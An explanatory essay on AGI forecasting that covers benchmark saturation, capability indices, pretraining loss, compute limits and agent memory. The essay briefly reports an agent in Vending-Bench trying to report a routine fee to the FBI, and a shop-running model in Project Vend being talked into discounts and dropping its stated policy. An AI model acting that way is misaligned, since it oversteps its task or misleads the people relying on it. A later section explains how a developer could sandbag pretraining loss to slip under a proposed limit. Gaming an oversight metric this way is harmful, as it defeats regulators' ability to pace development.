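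ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as its predecessor but harder puzzles. ARC Prize reported that in December 2025 the best competition entry scored 24 percent and the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6 percent. Nine months later, GPT-6 Astra reached 95.0 percent. Small teams also caught up quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an open-source entry able to run offline won the 2026 competition with 91.25 percent.

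In March 2026 ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a scoring rule that divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest early score, 0.50 percent, according to R&D World. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 percent for the newer GPT-5.5 in May, so a curve through those two scores would have shown no progress.

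By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9 percent with one that uses OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while OpenAI's features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. With those features, the model scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in GPT-5.6 Sol.

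The same model's two scores are 6.4 apart on the log-odds scale, which is more than two years of progress at the pace in the invented example. The higher score is a better guide to what customers can get from the model. But if a trend line switched from one scaffold to the other, a change in the surrounding software would look like a large gain in the model's ability.

| Test | Released | Early score of leading models | Best score by late 2026 |
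|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | November 2024 | Under 2% | 97.6% on Tier 4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Under 10% | 65.0% with tools |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Under 5% | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider's scaffold | March 2026 | No early score | 100% |

Small differences between models in these results mean little. OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the GPT-6 Astra launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

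ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not prove AGI. GPT-6 Astra's result surprised the foundation, which had expected people to remain more efficient. In one run, the model needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize maintained its position after the result because the games are closed-ended and follow fixed rules.

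In 2024 ARC Prize proposed a different test, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard, how long each version of its benchmark lasts is more informative than any one score. The first version lasted about five years, the second 18 months and the third six months, if the provider's scaffold counts. AI companies paying more attention to the tests probably explains some of the shortening, but attention alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold change.

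### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

If tests saturate this fast, no single one can support a long trend. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

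A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise around that point, and it is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard tasks. The log-odds of the score equal α(C − D), so if C grows at a steady rate, the log-odds on every benchmark rise in a straight line, as in the single-benchmark method.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 2.0 and slope 4, they would score 17 percent and 93 percent. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from known scores, by searching for the values that reproduce those scores with the smallest squared error. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

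GPT-2 and GPT-5 can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as models in between were tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. The scores determine only relative positions, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one easy benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

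The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues extended this trend to October 2028 and got a capability of 4.4, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30. Growth may already have sped up. Two lines fitted the data better than one, with growth of 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after it. However, when Ho and colleagues ran the same procedure on artificial data with no acceleration, it wrongly detected one 38 percent of the time on average.

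Epoch AI publishes the index on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. One of the paper's units equals about 24 points on this scale, and the faster of its two rates equals 16 points a year. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That model came out about 13 months after GPT-5, so the frontier gained roughly 15 points a year. By this rough comparison, AI kept up its post-2024 pace through September 2026 but did not accelerate further.

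The index also has the floor problem, because most scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. More basically, one number can't show that a model is better at some things than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on coding than its overall capability predicted, and several Claude models did worse on a test with images. Which model ranks first therefore depends on the mix of tests. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the maths benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167.

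### Why Anthropic's index can rise at a different rate

Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, from internal benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear account of how it differs from Epoch AI's index. His best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on maths.

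Two indices can rise at different rates because they weight the same abilities differently. Suppose maths ability gains 10 points a year throughout, while coding ability speeds up from 10 points a year to 20. An index that is one-quarter coding then rises 1.25 times as fast as before, and one that is three-quarters coding rises 1.75 times as fast, though both average the same progress correctly. METR's estimate that the AECI is now rising about 1.9 times faster can therefore be right even if Epoch AI's index shows no new acceleration.

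Whether a model appears ahead of trend also depends on which models it is compared with. On Anthropic's index, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to represent six months of progress in two months. When outside analysts converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it was on trend. A comment below Todd's article notes that both charts use the same Anthropic data, and that the conversion was only meant to allow comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. The different comparison groups could explain the contrast. Anthropic had been behind the frontier, so a model that caught up was a jump for the company but ordinary progress for the industry.

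Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely for signs that AI is speeding up AI research, because agentic coding is the more relevant skill. That seems right, but outsiders can't rerun the tests or check whether their mix has changed. An acceleration in both indexes would be much stronger evidence.

### What a high score leaves open

A model can score well because its training data contained the questions or answers. Researchers call this contamination, and Sarma and colleagues note evidence of it across widely used tests. FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI commissioned many of them and has had access to most of those problems and their solutions. That access is a reason to discount OpenAI's own score somewhat, but it can't explain most of the rise in scores, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8 percent on Tier 4.

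Testing models on new questions is a more direct check. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the original and 39.0 percent on the new version, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5 and 5.5 percent. The new tasks may be harder, so the drop is not a measure of contamination. But Astra's lead over Sol was larger on the new tasks, which suggests that its improvement was real.

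Developers can also train for a type of test without seeing its questions. OpenAI trained the o3 preview on 75 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. The rules allow this, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it helped. The risk for forecasters is that a company's score on one kind of puzzle rises faster than its models' other abilities.

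The largest gap is between answering questions and doing a job. Exam questions are even more self-contained than METR's tasks, and a wrong answer usually scores no lower than a blank. GPT-6.2 Astra, second on Artificial Analysis' overall index, guessed 59 percent of the time when it did not know a fact, by the firm's measure. An employee with that habit would need constant checking. The two models at the top of the ECI were among the six that fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee in Hong's test. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed FrontierMath's hardest tier but scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work.

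### Problems nobody had solved

Open problems in mathematics largely avoid contamination because they have no known solution to leak. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked them by how often papers mention them, which also keeps AI companies from choosing the problems that make them look best. It found that AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved 32 of the top 100 in six months. The previous record was four in a year. One recent result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic produced with internal Claude models in November 2026.

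Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which are single cases that disprove a general claim, made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found a similar share, 21 percent, in the results on 372 problems that OpenAI released in October. Some people had suspected that AI mainly finds counterexamples, because computers are good at searching. Some of the proofs are long, such as the 62-page proof for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions.

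The October release also gives a failure rate, which lists of successes usually lack. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model and reported results on about 9 percent of them. It listed 63 percent of those as fully solved, or roughly 6 percent of all the problems. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The high failure rate matters less here than it would on an exam, because specialists had failed to solve these problems and a company can afford many failures at that price.

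This is much stronger evidence about reasoning than any exam score. A forecaster who expected AGI late because they thought language models could only recombine known solutions now has little reason to keep that view. It is weaker evidence about milestones that involve whole jobs. Mathematicians had already chosen and stated the problems, and a computer can check many of the proofs line by line. AI researchers have to choose their own questions and run slow, expensive experiments whose results are often ambiguous. The proofs also have no immediate economic value. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for the October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas.

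It is also unclear how much of the work AI did alone. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. It rejected one solution because a co-author said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning. Forecasts of fully automated research need this strict count, but forecasts of how much AI speeds up human researchers can include such joint solutions.

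Epoch AI has begun turning unsolved problems into benchmarks. Its *About FrontierMath* describes a set that mathematicians have sorted by significance, and Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. AI systems have to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, which makes their scores easier to compare than a list of announced successes. But such a test becomes less useful as solutions are published, because later models may learn them.

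## Growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency

Some forecasters start from the inputs to AI progress, because a trend in benchmark scores doesn't show when whatever drives it is about to run out. The most important input is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

### Effective compute

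Better methods let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute counts both inputs:

E = C × A

C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If new methods reach last year's performance with a third of the operations, A has tripled.

The compute used to train leading models has historically grown about fourfold a year. If a developer matches that rate while algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so the new model should perform like one trained with last year's methods and 12 times last year's compute. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows by a factor of 24, or by a factor of 6 if the developer uses no more compute than last year.

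### How researchers estimate efficiency

Outsiders have to infer efficiency because AI companies rarely publish their methods. Epoch AI combines its capability scores with estimates of each model's training compute to separate the effect of more compute from that of better software. Suppose tenfold more compute raises capability by 0.5 units, while models trained with the same compute gain 0.4 units a year. A year of better methods then has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.4/0.5), or about 6.3. Ho and colleagues used this approach in December 2025 and found that efficiency grew about sixfold a year.

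*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three lower estimates. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4 a year. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3 a year from the falling price of running models, after restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

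The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the price of running a model is different from the cost of training it. Developers often train a smaller model for longer to make it cheaper to run, which makes training less efficient. The difference between annual factors of 3 and 6 also compounds. Over four years, a factor of 3 grows to 81 and a factor of 6 to 1,296.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

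In late 2026 the companies released data that bear on this more directly. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text gives the loss:

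L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the actual i-th token, and n is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. Perplexity is e^L, so researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent. Nearly all of the recent drop in loss came in 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older.

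*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 published models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The data are sparse, and speedups by a factor of about 4 to 10 are plausible.

Scaling laws suggest how large this change is. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) explains that loss falls as a power of compute, model size and data. A well-known 2020 estimate, co-authored by Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, put the exponent for compute at about 0.05. At that value, tenfold more compute cuts the loss by 11 percent, so a loss of 0.90 falls to 0.80, and the next tenfold cuts it only to 0.71. Steady growth in compute should therefore make the curve flatten. Under the same law, starting from 0.90, the old pace corresponds to effective compute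 growing 1.6-fold a year, and the new pace to 45-fold. The exponent for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the second figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, but it would still be much larger than the first.

### Speedup or catch-up?

OpenAI may simply have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems around March 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with much more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that month's new model in similar terms. On this account, the steep trend will end once OpenAI has used up the backlog. If AI is now finding better training methods, the trend could continue. Pachocki expects something like this, and wrote that an avalanche of pretraining advances could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

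Anthropic's figures favour the catch-up explanation. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to Pachocki, published the losses of the Claude models, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, lists them in detail. The losses fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. The strongest released model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, and Anthropic's best unreleased model had reached 0.225 by November. If the unreleased model is included, losses have fallen about twice as fast since April as they did before. That is a real acceleration, but it is far from sevenfold, and counting unreleased models only at the end of the period exaggerates it.

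Part of OpenAI's curve may also be an artefact, a concern Toby Ord has raised. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. GPT-4o also introduced a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, and it is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this. If tokens became 10 percent longer, a model that predicted the same text equally well would have a 10 percent higher loss per token. That would hide a drop in loss of about 0.08 in 2024, nearly as much as the whole published drop from GPT-3.5 to o3, and make the later speedup look larger than it was.

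### What loss leaves out, and how a company could game it

The loss says nothing about what a model gains from reinforcement learning later in training.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
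| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

(The two companies measured loss on different text, so only models from the same company are comparable in that column.)

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

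The mismatch also ran the other way in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but the Epoch Capabilities Index did not accelerate to match. In a research note of 5 December, METR hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model with lower loss would then score only slightly higher if it gained less from long reasoning.

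It is also hard to say what a given loss will mean in practice. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If loss keeps falling at the pace since February, a released model would reach 0.70 around April 2027. But as Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

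Pachocki wants companies to use loss when agreeing on limits to AI development, which would give them a reason to make their models' loss look worse. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that a very capable model could do without the letter "z". Suppose one token in 500 contains a "z" and the model assigns each of them a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰. Its measured loss rises by 100/500 = 0.2, nearly enough to cancel the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Kaplan worries about subtler changes, such as how a developer ends a training run or formats the test data. These would cost a company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low loss. The loss figures published so far predate any such limit, so this is mainly a problem for future forecasts.

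### Frontier models on modest compute

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there cautions that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

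If training compute had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it would have passed 10²⁷ within three years. Many 2026 Claude models used less than a tenth of that. Anthropic says outsiders have often overestimated its compute, which would also make their efficiency estimates too low. If analysts overestimate a new model's compute threefold, and compare it with a two-year-old model whose compute they have right, they understate yearly efficiency growth by a factor of √3, so a true tenfold yearly gain would look about sixfold.

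Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Some of the efficiency in the formula therefore comes from compute that a company used before the final training run. A forecaster who treats C and A as independent will miss that a chip shortage could slow both.

### Biological anchors

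The best-known forecast based on inputs, Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, predates most of this evidence. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra assumed that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and used biology to set several possible compute requirements, or anchors. The lowest, about 10²⁴ operations, is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up (10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds). The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the computation performed by all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra gave the most weight to anchors between about 10³⁰ and 10³⁶, which estimate the compute needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size with 2020 methods.

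To estimate when each compute requirement would be met, Cotra assumed that hardware would get cheaper, algorithms would improve, and spending would level off at around 1 percent of US GDP. In 2022, Cotra moved the resulting median forecast from 2050 to about 2040.

Cotra's assumption about algorithms has proved the least accurate. She expected the required compute to halve every two to three years, which is an efficiency gain of 1.3 to 1.4 times a year. Later estimates put the gain at 3 to 6 times a year. After six years of such gains, a 10²⁶-operation run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations at 2020 efficiency if the yearly factor was 3, and 5 × 10³⁰ if it was 6. The second figure is already above the lowest of the neural-network anchors, yet AI has not had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. Either that anchor is too low, or the gains don't compound so neatly, or the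 impact lags behind the capability. Cotra correctly expected growing inputs to keep producing more capable systems, but her compute estimates spanned 17 orders of magnitude, so most of the forecast depended on judgement.

### Which limits bind before 2030?

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and 2,000 times the 10²⁶ in Kaplan's post. A company at 10²⁶ that grew fourfold a year would not reach 2 × 10²⁹ until 2032. The nearer constraint is total computing power, which a company has to divide between training, experiments and customers.

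Chip supply limits training compute through two manufacturing steps: advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and production of the memory itself. Epoch AI still expected enough chips by 2030 for a training run using the equivalent of about 100 million H100s (range 20 to 400 million), Nvidia's leading chip of 2023. That would allow more than 2 × 10²⁹ operations. On these estimates, shortages can slow growth in training compute before 2030 but not stop it.

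Epoch AI found electricity to be the most restrictive of the limits it examined, and expected a single site to draw 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. In 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that electricity use by AI servers would grow about 30 percent a year to 2030. If chips also become 40 percent more energy-efficient each year, as they have been, AI computing power will grow by 1.3 × 1.4, or about 1.8-fold a year. One company can grow faster by taking a larger share of the total, but the industry as a whole can't. On this projection, electricity would hold the industry's growth well below fourfold a year even before 2030.

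Data will probably not limit pretraining before 2030. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. By a common rule of thumb, a training run that makes the best use of its compute needs about 0.3 × D² operations for D tokens. The full stock would therefore support a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations. A company that starts at 10²⁶ operations and increases its training compute fourfold a year would reach that level in late 2030. Developers who train small models on extra text will run short sooner, while repeated passes over the data and synthetic text delay the shortage. In reinforcement learning, the scarce resource is realistic tasks with reliable scoring.

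If spending keeps doubling each year, money must become a constraint before 2030. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta invested roughly $400 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres. Three more doublings would bring that to $3.2 trillion in 2028, about a tenth of US GDP. Todd argued in 2025 that such limits would start to take effect around 2030, so either AI becomes capable enough by then to drive its own progress or progress slows markedly. This is one reason some forecasts assign a high probability to AGI arriving in the next few years and a much lower one to each year after.

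### Will gains from reinforcement learning slow?

Time horizons are forecast to grow more slowly from 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizeable share of compute, because that share cannot keep rising as fast. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning's share rises from 1 to 50 percent over two years, compute for reinforcement learning grows 800-fold (16 × 50), or about 28-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth falls back to about fourfold a year. If ability rises with the logarithm of this compute, yearly gains from reinforcement learning then shrink by more than half.

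The timing of past speedups fits a one-time gain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic adopted reasoning-focused reinforcement learning later, which would leave less of the speedup to attribute to AI coding assistance. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

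Progress outside pretraining is still substantial, however. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) compared open reasoning models whose base models had the same loss. Their capability scores rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall (confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies, about half of recent progress would continue even if pretraining stopped improving.

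As of late 2026, the capability indices show no overall slowdown. But OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again at about the time the gains from reinforcement learning were due to fade. Pretraining gains could therefore have replaced those from reinforcement learning without changing the indices' overall trend, which would also help explain why a sevenfold change in the loss trend had so little visible effect on the scores.

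## Agents with memory and tools, and systems that modify themselves

Developers can improve a model's performance by training it better or by improving the system around it, as the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows. Forecasters disagree about whether memory and tools will be enough for AI to do whole jobs, or whether models must also learn from experience, as employees do.

### One long task, step by step

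Suppose an agent has to prepare a small company's tax return. Its context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at once, starts with the instructions and last year's return. Large context windows hold about a million tokens. The model didn't see this year's invoices in training, so it uses tools. It writes a command to search the company's mailbox, and the scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the window. Other tools read bank statements, do exact sums or open the tax authority's website, and the new facts they return also take up space in the window.

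After a few hundred emails, the context window is nearly full. The scaffold then replaces the older material with a summary written by the model, a step called compaction. This might shrink 900,000 tokens to 10,000, so most of the detail is lost. If a detail has a 95 percent chance of surviving each compaction, it has a 36 percent chance of surviving twenty.

To protect important details, the agent writes notes to a file or database outside the window. For example, it might note that the owner uses the company van for private trips half the time. When the agent gets to vehicle expenses, it searches the notes, and the scaffold copies the relevant ones back into the window. Many systems search by meaning, using software that converts the notes and the query into lists of numbers and returns the notes whose numbers are closest to the query's. A stored note keeps its exact wording, but a wrong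 one can mislead the agent for months. A detail only helps if the agent wrote it down, searches for it at the right moment and finds it.

The following year, the same model can start a new session with the old notes, but it can't keep reading all of them each time. If a task needs 600,000 tokens of a million-token window, 400,000 remain for notes. An agent that completes ten tasks a day and writes 2,000 tokens of notes on each fills that space in 20 days.

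Continual learning would change the model itself by updating its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Weights normally stay fixed while people use a model, so telling a chatbot that it did a good job doesn't change them, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The article compares language models with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly without overwriting old ones and the neocortex learns gradually. Language models have nothing like the hippocampus, and updating their weights after every new experience tends to damage what they already know.

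Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compares a model's context window to working memory, and its weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. In the same 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the host Dwarkesh Patel said that a version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token of training text, but 320 kilobytes in working memory for each token of context, roughly 35 million times as much. This difference may explain why models pick up a user's preferences so well within a session. Long contexts also need a lot of memory, because a million tokens at that rate would take up 320 gigabytes.

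### The same model with and without lessons

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests what memory adds to an agent that forecasts news events. The agent answered questions about the next day's events, so nobody could look up the answers. The system records each forecast, including the searches and reasoning, and turns the records into "skills", which are short written procedures. The agent retrieves the relevant skills when it gets a new question.

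With skills from 262 records, the agent's average error on numerical questions fell from 2.80 to 2.28 percent. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, fell from 0.135 to 0.122. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the skills account for the improvement.

With the skills, the agent needed 18 tool calls instead of 32 on questions that followed a fixed template, and it was at least as accurate. On open-ended questions it made slightly more tool calls, 34 instead of 30, but its error fell by about a third. These gains are useful, but each question is a separate task, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can build up months of knowledge about one employer.

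### Office work, freelance jobs and simulated businesses

Several benchmarks resemble paid work more closely than earlier tests, which used exam questions and puzzles. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers documents, spreadsheets and presentations from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take a person about seven hours each. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

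OSWorld, which Xie and colleagues released in 2024, has 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The model sees the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, and a program checks the result. People succeed on about 72 percent of the tasks.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, including architectural drawings, animations and video games. The freelancers took 29 hours per project on average. Reviewers judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

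The start-up Andon Labs tests whether agents keep pursuing a goal over a long period. In its Vending-Bench 2, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It must find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices, and its score is the final bank balance.

| Test | What the score means | Best early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
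| GDPval | Work at least as good as a professional's | 47.6% (September 2025) | 83.0% (March 2026) |
| OSWorld | Tasks completed | 12.2% (April 2024) | 75.0% on a revised version (March 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5% (October 2025) | 3.75% (early 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Money after one simulated year | $5,478 (November 2025) | $8,017 (February 2026) |

Models matched professionals on nearly half of GDPval's tasks in the same autumn that agents completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. The projects were about four times as long, and many required video, 3D models or several files that had to fit together. A GDPval result succeeds if a reviewer likes it as much as one professional's work, while a single corrupted file can make a freelance project fail. GDPval also supplies the background material for each task, which an employee would often have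 to find.

The vending machine results depend more on consistency than on the difficulty of any one step. In the first version of the test, in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more on average than the one person who tried it, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, it mistook the machine's daily $2 fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. Andon Labs found no clear connection between such failures and when the context window filled up, so a larger window alone would probably not have prevented them. The second version also left a lot of room for improvement, since Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

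In real businesses, agents also have to deal with customers who push back. In Anthropic's 2025 Project Vend trial, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. Employees talked it into giving discounts. When one questioned the policy, the model announced a plan to end the discounts but resumed them within days. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers later experiments of this kind, including a real café and a shop with AI managers that deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Its presenter, Rob Wiblin, considers the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

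The gap had narrowed by late 2026 but had not closed. AutomationBench and Hong's test showed that the strongest models still failed at much professional work. Those models were far stronger than the ones that had failed at freelance work a year earlier, so they probably did not lack the raw ability to solve hard problems.

### Does missing on-the-job learning delay AGI?

In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy objected to talk of a "year of agents" and predicted a "decade of agents" instead. He meant agents that a company could use like employees or interns. He said current agents could not fill that role because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and computers badly, and didn't remember what people told them. Patel asked why fixing this would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy replied that the problems seemed tractable but difficult, and that a decade was his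 intuition after some 15 years of watching predictions in the field.

Patel had made a more specific argument that June, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), that models don't carry what they learn in one session into the next. After spending more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast, he rated models about five out of ten on simple jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. His human editors had also started out imperfect, but they improved by noticing their own mistakes and learning what his audience liked.

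Patel argued that better instructions don't fix this, and compared the problem to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Nobody learns the instrument that way, however good the notes are. Patel had similarly seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, undo improvements they had worked out together because the session summary left out the reasons for them.

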